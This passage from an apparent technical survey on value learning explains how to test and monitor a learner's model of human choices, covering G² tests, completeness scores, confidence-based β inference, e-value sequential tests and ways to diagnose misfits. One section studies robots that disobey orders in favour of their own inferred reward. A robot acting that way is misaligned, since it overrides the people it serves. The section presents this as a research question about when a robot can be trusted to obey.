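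The G² test assumes that every choice is independent. If the impatient person made only ten real decisions on each menu and repeated each one five times out of habit, the record would still contain 100 choices and give a G² of 26.5, but it would hold no more information than 20 independent choices, for which G² is 5.3. To allow for habits, the designer can resample whole days or weeks of the record instead of single choices and see how much the difference between the menus varies.

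A designer who tries many tests will eventually find an apparent misfit by chance, even if the model is correct. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, a correct model fails at least one 64 percent of the time. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The misfit in the full record of 100 choices would remain significant even after correcting for 100,000 tests, but the misfit in the record of 20 choices would not remain significant after correcting for three. Alternatively, the designer can explore one half of the record freely, then run a single planned test on the other half. Rerunning a test each time new choices arrive creates the same problem and requires methods designed for repeated testing as data accumulate.

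### Measuring the size of a misfit

A p-value depends on both the size of a misfit and the amount of data. Suppose someone picks B 54.5 percent of the time on one menu and 55.5 percent on the other. With 100,000 choices per menu, G² is about 20, close to the impatient person's 26.5, even though a one-point difference would rarely matter. Every human model is slightly wrong, so the test will reject any of them given enough choices.

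Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, suggest also reporting completeness, the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best).

E_naive is the prediction error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random, and E_model is the error of the fitted model. E_best is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same information. With many choices per menu, the designer can estimate E_best with a lookup table that predicts each menu's average from past choices. The designer should measure the errors on held-out choices to avoid rewarding overfitting.

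If we ignore sampling noise, the squared error on the impatient person's choices is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.2475 for the single-gap model and 0.185 for the lookup table. The single-gap model is therefore only 4 percent complete for this person, compared with 99 percent for the person with the one-point difference.

Completeness and G² are closely related. If we use average log loss as the error, G² is the gap between the model's error and the lookup table's on the fitted choices, multiplied by twice the number of choices. For the impatient person, this is 0.1325 × 200, or 26.5. As more choices are recorded, G² grows, while completeness settles at a fixed value.

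The 2019 working paper *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* applied the measure to three kinds of behaviour. For gambles, it evaluated prospect theory on 8,906 reports of the sure payment people considered as good as a gamble. For games, it evaluated a model in which players assume that others think less deeply than they do. For sequences, it evaluated a model in which people who try to imitate coin flips switch too often between heads and tails.

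| Behaviour | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup-table error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First moves in games with no plainly bad action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First moves in games with one obvious action | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's error comes from variation that the gambles cannot predict, so better predictions would need new features, such as who is choosing. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their answers to a few other gambles, the lookup table's error fell to 55.45. For imitated coin flips, there is more to gain from a better theory, because the seven earlier flips used by the existing theory of those flips support much better predictions than it makes.

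Completeness can therefore be high because the benchmark is poor. If the impatient person's record did not show whether A was available today, the lookup table would have only one row. Its error would then also be 0.2475, and the single-gap model would look 100 percent complete.

Completeness can also be high because the model is too flexible, as when the learner fits a separate gap to each menu. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that when a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, a good fit is little evidence that it is relevant. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits arbitrary made-up behaviour. If we pick the choice frequencies for two menus at random, a model with a single gap has on average half the squared error of a coin flip, while a model with separate gaps has none.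 A good fit is therefore more informative for the single-gap model, because that model could have fitted badly.

A stricter approach is to set the parameters before looking at the record. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) took parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the gambles in the test. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85 percent. Disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations, kept only 3 percent, so almost all of its apparent success came from fitting.

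A single completeness score can hide a failure on the menus that matter most, just as the games model's score depends heavily on which games the researchers include. Suppose A is available today on only 5 percent of the impatient person's occasions. The single-gap model predicts that they will pick B 77.5 percent of the time and is 86 percent complete overall. But on the occasions when A is available today, they pick B only 30 percent of the time, and the model does worse than a coin flip at predicting their choices. If the learner will act mainly on those occasions, the designer should calculate completeness for those occasions alone.

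## Monitoring the human model during interaction

A deployed value learner keeps acting while the person makes new choices, so a fault in its human model can do harm before anyone tests the model on stored data. A monitor continuously checks the model against the new choices and raises an alarm when they stop matching it.

A good monitor rarely raises an alarm while the model is right. It also has a short detection delay, the time or number of observations between the model's failure and the alarm. These aims conflict because a more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

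### Treating β as confidence in the model

A person's actions can look random to a learner because the person is careless, or because the learner's model leaves out what the person is trying to do. In both cases the best-fitting β is low. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats β as a measure of how much a robot can trust its model. The robot is a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. It assumes the person is heading straight for a known goal. If the person steps around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, β falls and the robot predicts a wider range of possible movements.

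The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. When the person takes action u at position x, the robot updates each probability by Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′)·b(β′),

where the sum runs over all the values of β.

Suppose a person can step in four directions, and the model assigns a step ahead a value 1 higher than a step in any other direction. For simplicity, the robot considers only β = 0 and β = 2 and initially gives them equal probability. At β = 2, the person steps ahead with probability 0.71 and in each other direction with probability 0.096. At β = 0, every direction has probability 0.25. A step to the side therefore multiplies the odds of β = 0 by 0.25/0.096, or 2.6. Three such steps raise the probability of β = 0 from 50 percent to 72, 87 and then 95 percent. The predicted probability that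 the next step is ahead falls from 48 to 27 percent.

A long run of normal behaviour would make this update slow to react. After taking 100 steps ahead, the person would have to take 112 steps in other directions before the probability of β = 0 reached 90 percent. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the belief drift back towards a uniform one between observations, so older actions count for less. If each step replaces 10 percent of the belief with the original even split, five steps in other directions are enough. This drift also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who follows the model with β = 2 will take five such steps in a row about once every 700 steps.

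The robot averages its predictions over the possible values of β and rejects any path on which the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent. To save time, it checks the riskiest moment on each path instead of adding up the risk along the path. This understates the total risk, although the robot keeps replanning as the person moves.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When the person walked straight to the known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When the person avoided the spill, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In a third test, the person walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one.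 The robot that inferred β finished several seconds faster but stayed no further from the person than the others.

A low β does not make the predictions fully cautious. At β = 0, the model predicts independent random steps, which mostly cancel out. After 16 such steps, a person would typically be about four step lengths from where they started, whereas a person walking straight to an unknown goal would be 16 step lengths away.

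Later work extends the approach to other predictors and to several people at once. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied it to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. The network has no reward function, so they used β to widen its predictions. At the lowest confidence they allowed, the spread was nearly six times the network's own. They replayed two recorded scenes to a simulated car travelling at 21 metres per second. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the far lane. With the monitor, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped safely. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the distances were 48 metres with the monitor and 6 metres without it. Confidence recovered in both scenes as the network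 began to predict the manoeuvre correctly. Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence by hand on the same two scenes, so the results don't show how reliable the monitor is.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, infer β together with each person's goal, using three values of β. They run the predictions in parallel on a graphics processor and update them 125 times a second, which is fast enough for a robot to move among several people. This eliminates most of the detection delay due to computing, but the robot still has to wait for the person to do something unexpected.

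Some newer work replaces β with a richer description of the person. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates which of several levels of strategic reasoning a person is using while they share control of a machine. The evaluation used simulated people who reasoned at those same levels, so it did not test whether the method would detect a person whose reasoning fits none of them.

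### Inferring the reward and β together

The quadcopter is given the walker's reward function, apart from the occasional unknown goal. A value learner must also infer the reward function, and it could treat behavior caused by a feature missing from its model as evidence about the features it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by having the robot keep a joint belief over β and the reward weights θ, which set how much each feature matters.

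The joint belief works only if the weights have a fixed size, because doubling θ and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, the learner could always shrink θ instead of lowering β. Bobu and colleagues therefore require θ to have length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. β then measures how strongly the person's behaviour follows the best available combination of features.

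Bobu and colleagues have the robot raise an alarm if, for every possible θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. An alarm means that no combination of the known features makes the person's behaviour look deliberate. The threshold has no universal value, and they suggest setting it with a few simulated examples.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

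| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | One demonstration | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several sets of weights plausible | Right weights, fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No weights favoured, lowest β | The same, more strongly |
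| The same, from another starting position | No | Some gave a high β for avoiding the laptop | Low β, laptop slightly favoured |

The second row shows how a false alarm could arise. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration was to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot treated this as noise. More demonstrations solved this problem.

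The last row shows a missed alarm. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that the people who took these paths cared about the laptop. Other people took paths that passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. The monitor can miss a fault when a known feature is correlated with the missing one, unless the learner also sees situations in which the two are not correlated.

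### Estimating β from a single push

Joint inference is too slow when a person corrects a moving robot by pushing it. For this case, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number k is how many independent directions a push can have, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized.

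Suppose a robot can represent only height above the table, with k = 2 and λ = 1. A person pushes the arm 3 units down and 1 unit sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in squared effort is 10 − 9 = 1 and β̂ is 1. For a push of 3 units down and 4 units sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and β̂ is only 0.06. Most of the effort in the second push didn't change the height, so the person was probably trying to change something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, an earlier paper by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), gives the example of someone who pushes an arm away from their body and happens to move it nearer the table. A robot that ignores the inefficiency will learn to stay close to the table.

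Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 people to find out which values of β̂ suggest that the robot's model lacks a relevant feature. They calculated β̂ with and without the feature in the model, and the values were significantly higher with it. The robot then used these two distributions to estimate the probability that each new correction concerned a feature in its model, and it learned less from a correction when that probability was low.

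Another 12 people took part in a user study. The robot carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it towards a path that the researchers had shown them. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than learning with a fixed β did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The study was small and most participants had a technical background, but it shows that the monitor can reduce the harm from a missing feature and does little harm when nothing is missing.

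### A low β has several possible causes

Suppose the learner fixes the value gap at 1 or −1 and infers β from all 100 of the impatient person's choices. The person chose B in 55 of them, so the best fit has a gap of 1 and β = ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the threshold were 0.5, the monitor would raise an alarm.

Another person might pick B 55 percent of the time on both menus because they often press the wrong button. The learner again infers β = 0.20 and raises the same alarm, although its human model describes this person correctly. A third person might choose carefully but hardly care which reward they get. The learner infers a low β for them too, because it has fixed the size of the reward gap.

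Fitting a separate β for each menu distinguishes the impatient person from the other two. β cannot go below 0, so if the gap is 1, the best fit is 0 when A is available today and 1.39 when both rewards are delayed. If the gap is −1, the values are 0.85 and 0. The noisy and indifferent people would have a β of about 0.20 on both menus. To use this test, the designer has to know which situations to separate.

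Forgetting can also hide the problem. Suppose the person first makes the 50 choices with A available today, then the 50 delayed choices, and the learner remembers only the latest 50. After the first block it infers a gap of −1 with β = 0.85, and after the second it infers a gap of 1 with β = 1.39. Its confidence is fairly high both times, so the designer should watch for reversals in the inferred preference as well as for a low β.

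Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong Boltzmann model. They regard flexible reward functions as a bigger limitation, because some reward will nearly always explain a single demonstration. Only a large and varied set of demonstrations can rule out every wrong reward.

### How long β takes to fall

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest possible detection delay for a robot in a simulated bookshop. The robot assumes a person is walking to the door, and it considers only two values of β, 0 and 1. It observes the person every 0.45 seconds and raises an alarm when the probability of β = 0 reaches 90 percent. The researchers modeled the robot's belief as part of a system controlled by the person's movements, then searched for the movements that would trigger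 the alarm soonest.

With an even prior, the shortest delay ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person stood. At the assumed walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person could cover 0.5 to 1.6 metres before the alarm. In open space near the door, walking directly away shows at once that the person is not going there. In a cramped corner, every free path could plausibly lead to the door, so the robot needs more observations.

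These are best cases. A real person does not choose movements to expose the robot's mistake, so the delay will usually be longer.

The delay also grows if the robot starts out confident in its model. Raising the probability of β = 0 from 50 to 90 percent requires evidence that favours β = 0 by a factor of 9. Starting from 10 percent, the factor is 81, or 9 squared, so the robot needs twice as many equally informative observations. Starting from 1 percent, it needs roughly three times as many as from 50 percent. However, starting out confident also reduces false alarms.

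### Refused orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a monitor for robots that receive orders. The robot infers a person's reward function from the orders, then takes the action that ranks highest under that function, even if the person ordered something else. Disobedience can be useful because people sometimes give bad orders. But a robot whose reward model is missing features disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that follows every order.

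A maximum-likelihood learner chooses the reward weights that make the observed orders most probable. Such a learner should nearly always follow a person's first order, and the monitor relies on this property. If some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one, scaling those weights up pushes the predicted probability of the order towards 1. Once that probability passes one half, the order must be the most probable action. Under the Boltzmann model it is then also the action with the highest reward, so the learner follows it. The designer has to cap the size of the weights, because otherwise the likelihood keeps rising and has no maximum.

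The learner refuses a first order only if no weights make that order the best action. Suppose three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If a person orders it, they either made a mistake or care about something the features leave out.

A Bayesian learner that acts on its average estimate lacks this property, because its prior can outweigh a single order. Its refusals are therefore harder to interpret.

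Milli and colleagues turn the property into a test:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each order, it fits the reward weights to that order alone, as if it were the first.
3. It records whether it would have followed the order under those weights.
4. If the share it would have followed is clearly below 1, the robot concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its inferred reward.

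In the simulations, people chose among ten actions, usually with ten features, and the trial period lasted ten orders. The test improved results over ordinary maximum-likelihood learning when the robot lacked features, and it did not reduce performance after the trial period when the robot lacked none.

How well the test works depends on how many features the robot knows. If it knows only one feature and has ten possible actions, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the robot would refuse the other eight. If the person's orders had nothing to do with that feature, the robot would refuse about 80 percent of them. With ten features and ten actions in general position, each action is best under some set of weights, so the robot would never refuse a first order. A robot with many features can therefore pass the test even if it lacks an important one.

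Random orders can also cause refusals. A careless person who cares only about the one known feature will sometimes order one of the eight middle actions, so the designer needs to know how often a person with the assumed β would give such orders. Ten orders are too few to detect a mild fault reliably. If the robot would refuse 10 percent of first orders, it has a 35 percent chance of refusing none of the ten.

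The impatient person never triggers this monitor. With two options, each choice is the best one under some value gap, so the learner would follow every first order. The monitor also can't detect a wrong β, because that only rescales the inferred weights.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Rerunning the likelihood-ratio test as choices arrive raises the false-alarm rate quickly. If the designer runs a 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points, a correct model will fail at least once about 19 percent of the time, and with unlimited reruns it will eventually fail.

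*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) gives a test for whether two streams of data share the same rate. A learner with a single value gap assumes that the two menus share the same rate. The test uses e-values, which are scores that are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 if the model is right.

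One way to understand e-values is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the model at odds the model treats as fair. If the model is right, the gambler cannot expect to make money. If each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, the gambler's wealth is the product of the results, and it satisfies Ville's inequality:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5 percent, the designer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20. If the model is right, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent, however often the designer checks it and whenever they stop.

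For the impatient person, the test takes the choices in pairs, one from each menu. The gambler bets that the person picks B 30 percent of the time when A is available today and 80 percent when both rewards are delayed. The comparison uses the average, 55 percent, for both menus. Each choice multiplies the gambler's wealth by its probability under the bet divided by its probability under the comparison.

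| Choice | A today, B in a week | Both a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 0.70/0.45 = 1.56 | 0.20/0.45 = 0.44 |
| Person picks B | 0.30/0.55 = 0.55 | 0.80/0.55 = 1.45 |

If the person picks A today and B from the delayed menu, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.56 × 1.45, or 2.26. The opposite pattern multiplies it by 0.24.

The bet stays fair even if the shared rate isn't 55 percent. Suppose the person picks B with the same probability p on both menus. The expected factor is 1.56 − 1.01p on one menu and 0.44 + 1.01p on the other. These add up to 2, so their product is at most 1.

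With the impatient person, the gambler reaches $20 after about 13 pairs, or 26 choices, on average, and after four pairs at the earliest. On the original record of 50 choices from each menu, the gambler's wealth grows to about $570,000. The natural logarithm of 570,000 is about 13.25, half the likelihood-ratio test's G² of 26.5. With the noisy person, who picks B 55 percent of the time on both menus, the wealth typically shrinks to less than a millionth of a dollar.

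### Choosing the bet and restarting it

The gambler in this calculation used the person's true frequencies, which a designer wouldn't know. Turner and colleagues explain that a poor bet doesn't change the limit on false alarms but does affect how long detection takes. It can even prevent detection. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 55 percent and the gambler bets on 80 percent. If the model predicts 50 percent, the gambler typically loses about 14 percent of their wealth on each observation, even though the model is wrong.

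The designer can avoid this by spreading the money over many possible rates, or by basing each bet on the choices seen so far. If they suspect a particular fault, such as hyperbolic discounting, they can write down a corrected model in advance and bet on its predictions. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) develops this approach, including a version in which the designer adopts the correction if the wealth reaches an upper limit and drops it if the wealth falls to a lower one.

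A single continuous bet is slow to detect a late change. Suppose someone picks B 55 percent of the time on both menus for 50 pairs, then becomes impatient. When the change happens, the gambler has lost almost everything and needs nearly 70 more pairs to reach $20.

An e-detector solves this by starting a new $1 bet at every pair and adding up the wealth of all the bets. If the model is right, the total grows by at most $1 per pair on average, so an alarm set at $1,000 takes at least 1,000 pairs on average to go off by mistake. When a person becomes impatient, the bet that starts then takes about 28 pairs to reach $1,000 on its own, however long the person behaved normally before. However, the e-detector will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas the single bet has a 95 percent chance of never raising one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) draws the same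 distinction between e-values for testing a fixed claim and e-detectors for finding a change.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts to monitor models that predict which borrowers will default. It tests the calibration slope, which measures whether differences in predicted log odds match differences in actual log odds. The test is designed not to respond to changes in the overall number of defaults. In a Bradley–Terry model, this slope is the person's real β divided by the learner's assumed β, so a similar test could monitor β with a known limit on false alarms.

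A designer may want to run several tests at once, for example one each for impatience, habits and careless errors. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the tests depend on each other. With ten tests, the designer can raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one test finds anything, its wealth must reach about 200. For the impatient person, this adds about nine pairs to the delay.

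An alarm does not show how large the misfit is. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) extends the two-stream test to give a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates, and the designer can also check this interval at any time.

### False alarms and delays compared

The monitors give very different results for the impatient person and for the noisy person with the same overall share of B.

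| Monitor | Noisy person | Impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| One β for all choices | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A separate β for each menu, with a gap of 1 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 and 1.39 |
| Refused first orders | None | None |
| Gambler's wealth after 50 pairs | $0.0000004 | $570,000 |

The sequential test does best because it checks for this particular fault. It would miss a fault that affected both menus equally, such as a missing feature that shifts every choice towards B. Inferring β requires no guess about the fault, but it gives no general limit on false alarms. A threshold that works for one task may also not work for another.

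The delays are harder to compare. The robot in the bookshop can detect a fault after two to six observations because a walker can move in many directions, some of which are very unlikely under the robot's model. A choice between two options carries much less information, so the sequential test needs about 26 choices, or nearly a month if the person makes one choice a day.

A sequential test's limit on false alarms also depends on its assumptions, including that choices are independent. Suppose the noisy person makes one real decision on each menu and repeats it five times out of habit. There is a 25 percent chance that they pick A today and B from the delayed menu. If they do, the gambler's wealth reaches 2.26⁵, or about $59, and the test raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at least 25 percent, above the 5 percent limit.

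Real data can violate the assumptions just as badly. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. It recommends counting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data, checking the data for dependence and testing the software on data that satisfy the assumptions. The designer of a value learner can test the software on choices simulated from the fitted human model, then use records from periods when the model predicted well to see how the monitor handles habits and other patterns in real behaviour. The paper also found that the system's automatic response to the alarms caused the harm, so that response needs separate testing.

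## Working out which part of the model is wrong

An alarm shows that a person's choices do not match the learner's model, but it does not identify the cause, and the repair depends on the cause. A learner that treats a missing feature as noise will ignore something the person wants, and one that treats noise as a bias will correct for a mistake the person doesn't make.

### Rival explanations

Each explanation in the table predicts how choices will respond to a particular change, so the designer can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

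| Explanation | Pattern in the choices | Question that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary on every menu, most when the options are close in value | Ask the same question again and see whether the answers vary in no particular order |
| Bias | Errors go the same way in one kind of situation | Change only the suspected trigger, such as the delay |
| False belief | Choices would make sense if the world worked differently | Tell the person the truth, then ask again |
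| Missing feature | Choices depend on something the learner does not measure | Offer options that match on every known feature but differ in the suspected one |
| Wrong menu | The person never takes an option that looks better | Show every option, then ask again |
| Mixed population | Each person is consistent, but people disagree | Ask one person all the questions |
| Still learning | Choices shift with experience, then settle | Repeat an early question much later |

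Most of these could produce the impatient person's record, in which B's share is 30 percent when A is available today and 80 percent when both rewards are delayed by a month. Noise alone could not, because changing β never moves a choice share across 50 percent. The app might hide B behind a second screen when A is available today, or the person might think B often fails to arrive unless they order it far ahead. Two people might also share the account, one who shops for today and one who plans. Asking one person both questions, with A and B on the same screen and payment guaranteed, would rule out these three explanations.

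Someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently each time, which can look like noise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this will make the person look imperfectly rational. To check for this, the designer can allow "I can't compare these" as an answer, or add $1 to one option. The extra dollar should settle the choice for someone who is merely indifferent, but it may not for someone who can't compare the options.

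People may also choose actions to teach the learner, for example by exaggerating a movement so that a robot notices it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan, which found that a learner that wrongly assumes the person is teaching always does worse than one that wrongly assumes they are not. Taking choices literally is therefore the safer default.

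### Present bias or a change of mind

Suppose the impatient person answered the 50 questions about delayed rewards in January and the 50 questions offering A immediately in February, when the same rewards came due. B's share fell from 80 to 30 percent, which could be because of present bias, meaning extra weight on whatever is available now, or because the person had become less willing to wait, whatever the delay.

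A third menu separates these explanations. In January, the designer also offers A that day or B a week later.

| Question | B's share under present bias | B's share after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| January, A in February | 80% | 80% |
| February, A that day | 30% | 30% |
| January, A that day | 30% | 80% |

Ten independent answers to the third question are usually enough. If the designer infers present bias when the person picks B five times or fewer, the error rate is below 5 percent under either explanation. If January has passed, the designer can ask in February about rewards in March, and the two predictions swap.

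A change of mind is a serious possible explanation for choices that are inconsistent over time. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people switched to the smaller reward as both delays shrank, which is what present bias predicts. But Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) compared all three kinds of question experimentally. About half of the people whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences, meaning that on any given day, adding the same delay to both rewards did not change their choice. Present bias cannot explain their inconsistency.

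The dates themselves can also affect the choice. *Time consistency and stationarity* uses an example about having wine on a particular day to show that someone can treat two dates differently without disagreeing with their future self. If the person's rent is due in January, they may take A that month because of the rent rather than impatience.

New information can also cause reversals. Suppose B is worth 10 more than A on three days out of ten and 1 less on the others, and the person learns which kind of day it is only when it arrives. B is worth 2.3 more on average, so a consistent person picks it a month ahead, but on the day they pick it only 30 percent of the time. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* shows that reversals are much weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear when people receive information between the two choices. For one common class of preferences,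 only a reversal that happens every time rules out consistency.

The third menu cannot distinguish present bias from daily news, because both predict 30 percent whenever A is available that day. The designer could instead offer to make the January choice binding for a small fee. Someone who expects useful news should refuse, while someone who expects to give in to temptation may pay. A refusal doesn't rule out present bias, because a present-biased person who doesn't foresee the temptation will also refuse.

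### Comparing named explanations

If the designer can list the possible explanations, a Bayesian learner can calculate how probable each one is:

P(explanation | choices) ∝ P(explanation) × ∫ P(choices | θ, explanation)·P(θ | explanation) dθ,

where θ stands for the explanation's unknown parameters. The integral averages over all their values, so an explanation that works only for a few values gets less credit.

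One explanation is that the impatient person has the same chance of picking B on both menus, and another is that each menu has its own chance. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, the 100 choices are about 100,000 times as probable under the second explanation. At the best-fitting values the ratio is about 570,000, so averaging over the possible chances penalises the extra parameter by a factor of between 5 and 6. However, present bias and a change of mind predict the same shares on the recorded menus, so these data don't change their relative probability.

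Evans and colleagues apply this method to someone walking to lunch. Each hypothetical walker has tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a noise level, a discount rate and one of three types. The first type does not discount. The other two discount hyperbolically, but the "naive" type doesn't foresee temptation, while the "sophisticated" type foresees it and plans around it. The learner calculates the probability of every combination on a grid.

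In one example, the walker goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café they take a detour that avoids the doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café, while a learner that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 percent judged that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were close to evenly split. Since the walker was invented, the test shows only that the learner's inference is about as plausible as a human one.

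A few actions often fit several explanations. When participants knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, they explained a single lunch choice by false beliefs or plain preferences more often than by temptation. The learner ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the naive walker's route only if the walker values the café slightly more than the doughnuts. In another experiment, participants who had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information rated temptation as the best explanation.

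### Inferring false beliefs

People may act sensibly given a wrong idea of how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer that idea from tasks where the learner is given the reward. They assume the person follows the maximum causal entropy model, but with the person's own beliefs about what each action does. The learner finds the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable, then holds them fixed while it infers rewards in new tasks.

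Watching someone do a single task is not enough to work out what they believe their actions will do, even if the learner knows their goal. If the person is trying to reach a door, the learner can explain any action by supposing the person thought it would take them straight there. If the person heads for different doors at different times, the same beliefs have to explain the routes to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also limit the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce.

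The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. They inferred that players believed the game was slower than it was. They used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and adjusted the controls to take them there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, players gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with this help and 2.75 without it.

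This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody could check whether they were the players' real beliefs. The researchers tested reward inference only on simulated people. In that test, learning rewards and beliefs together worked much worse than learning the beliefs first from known rewards.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Known rewards also help the designer measure noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a calibration phase in which people give feedback as if they wanted a reward the researchers had chosen. The learner then picks the β that makes this feedback most probable. For example, if two options differ by 1 point and a person picks the better one 18 times out of 20, β is ln(18/2), or 2.2. If they pick it 12 times out of 20 with a clumsier interface, β is ln(12/8), or 0.4.

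Calibration can narrow down the cause of an alarm. The designer chose the calibration reward, so it cannot contain a feature the learner lacks. If β is low during calibration, the fault is probably in how the person chooses or in the interface. If β is high during calibration but low on ordinary tasks, a missing feature or wrong menu is more likely. This reasoning assumes that people can set aside their own preferences and pursue the assigned reward, which may be difficult in some settings, according to the paper.

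The best type of feedback to request also depends on β. In simulations with the same β for every feedback type, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when it was low. This is because a poor demonstrator has many uninformative paths to choose from, which a comparison can leave out. In another simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for all three chose its requests badly, and correcting β was particularly important for choosing what to request.

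The paper also reports a test with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting β on four rewards improved learning from demonstrations on the fifth and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

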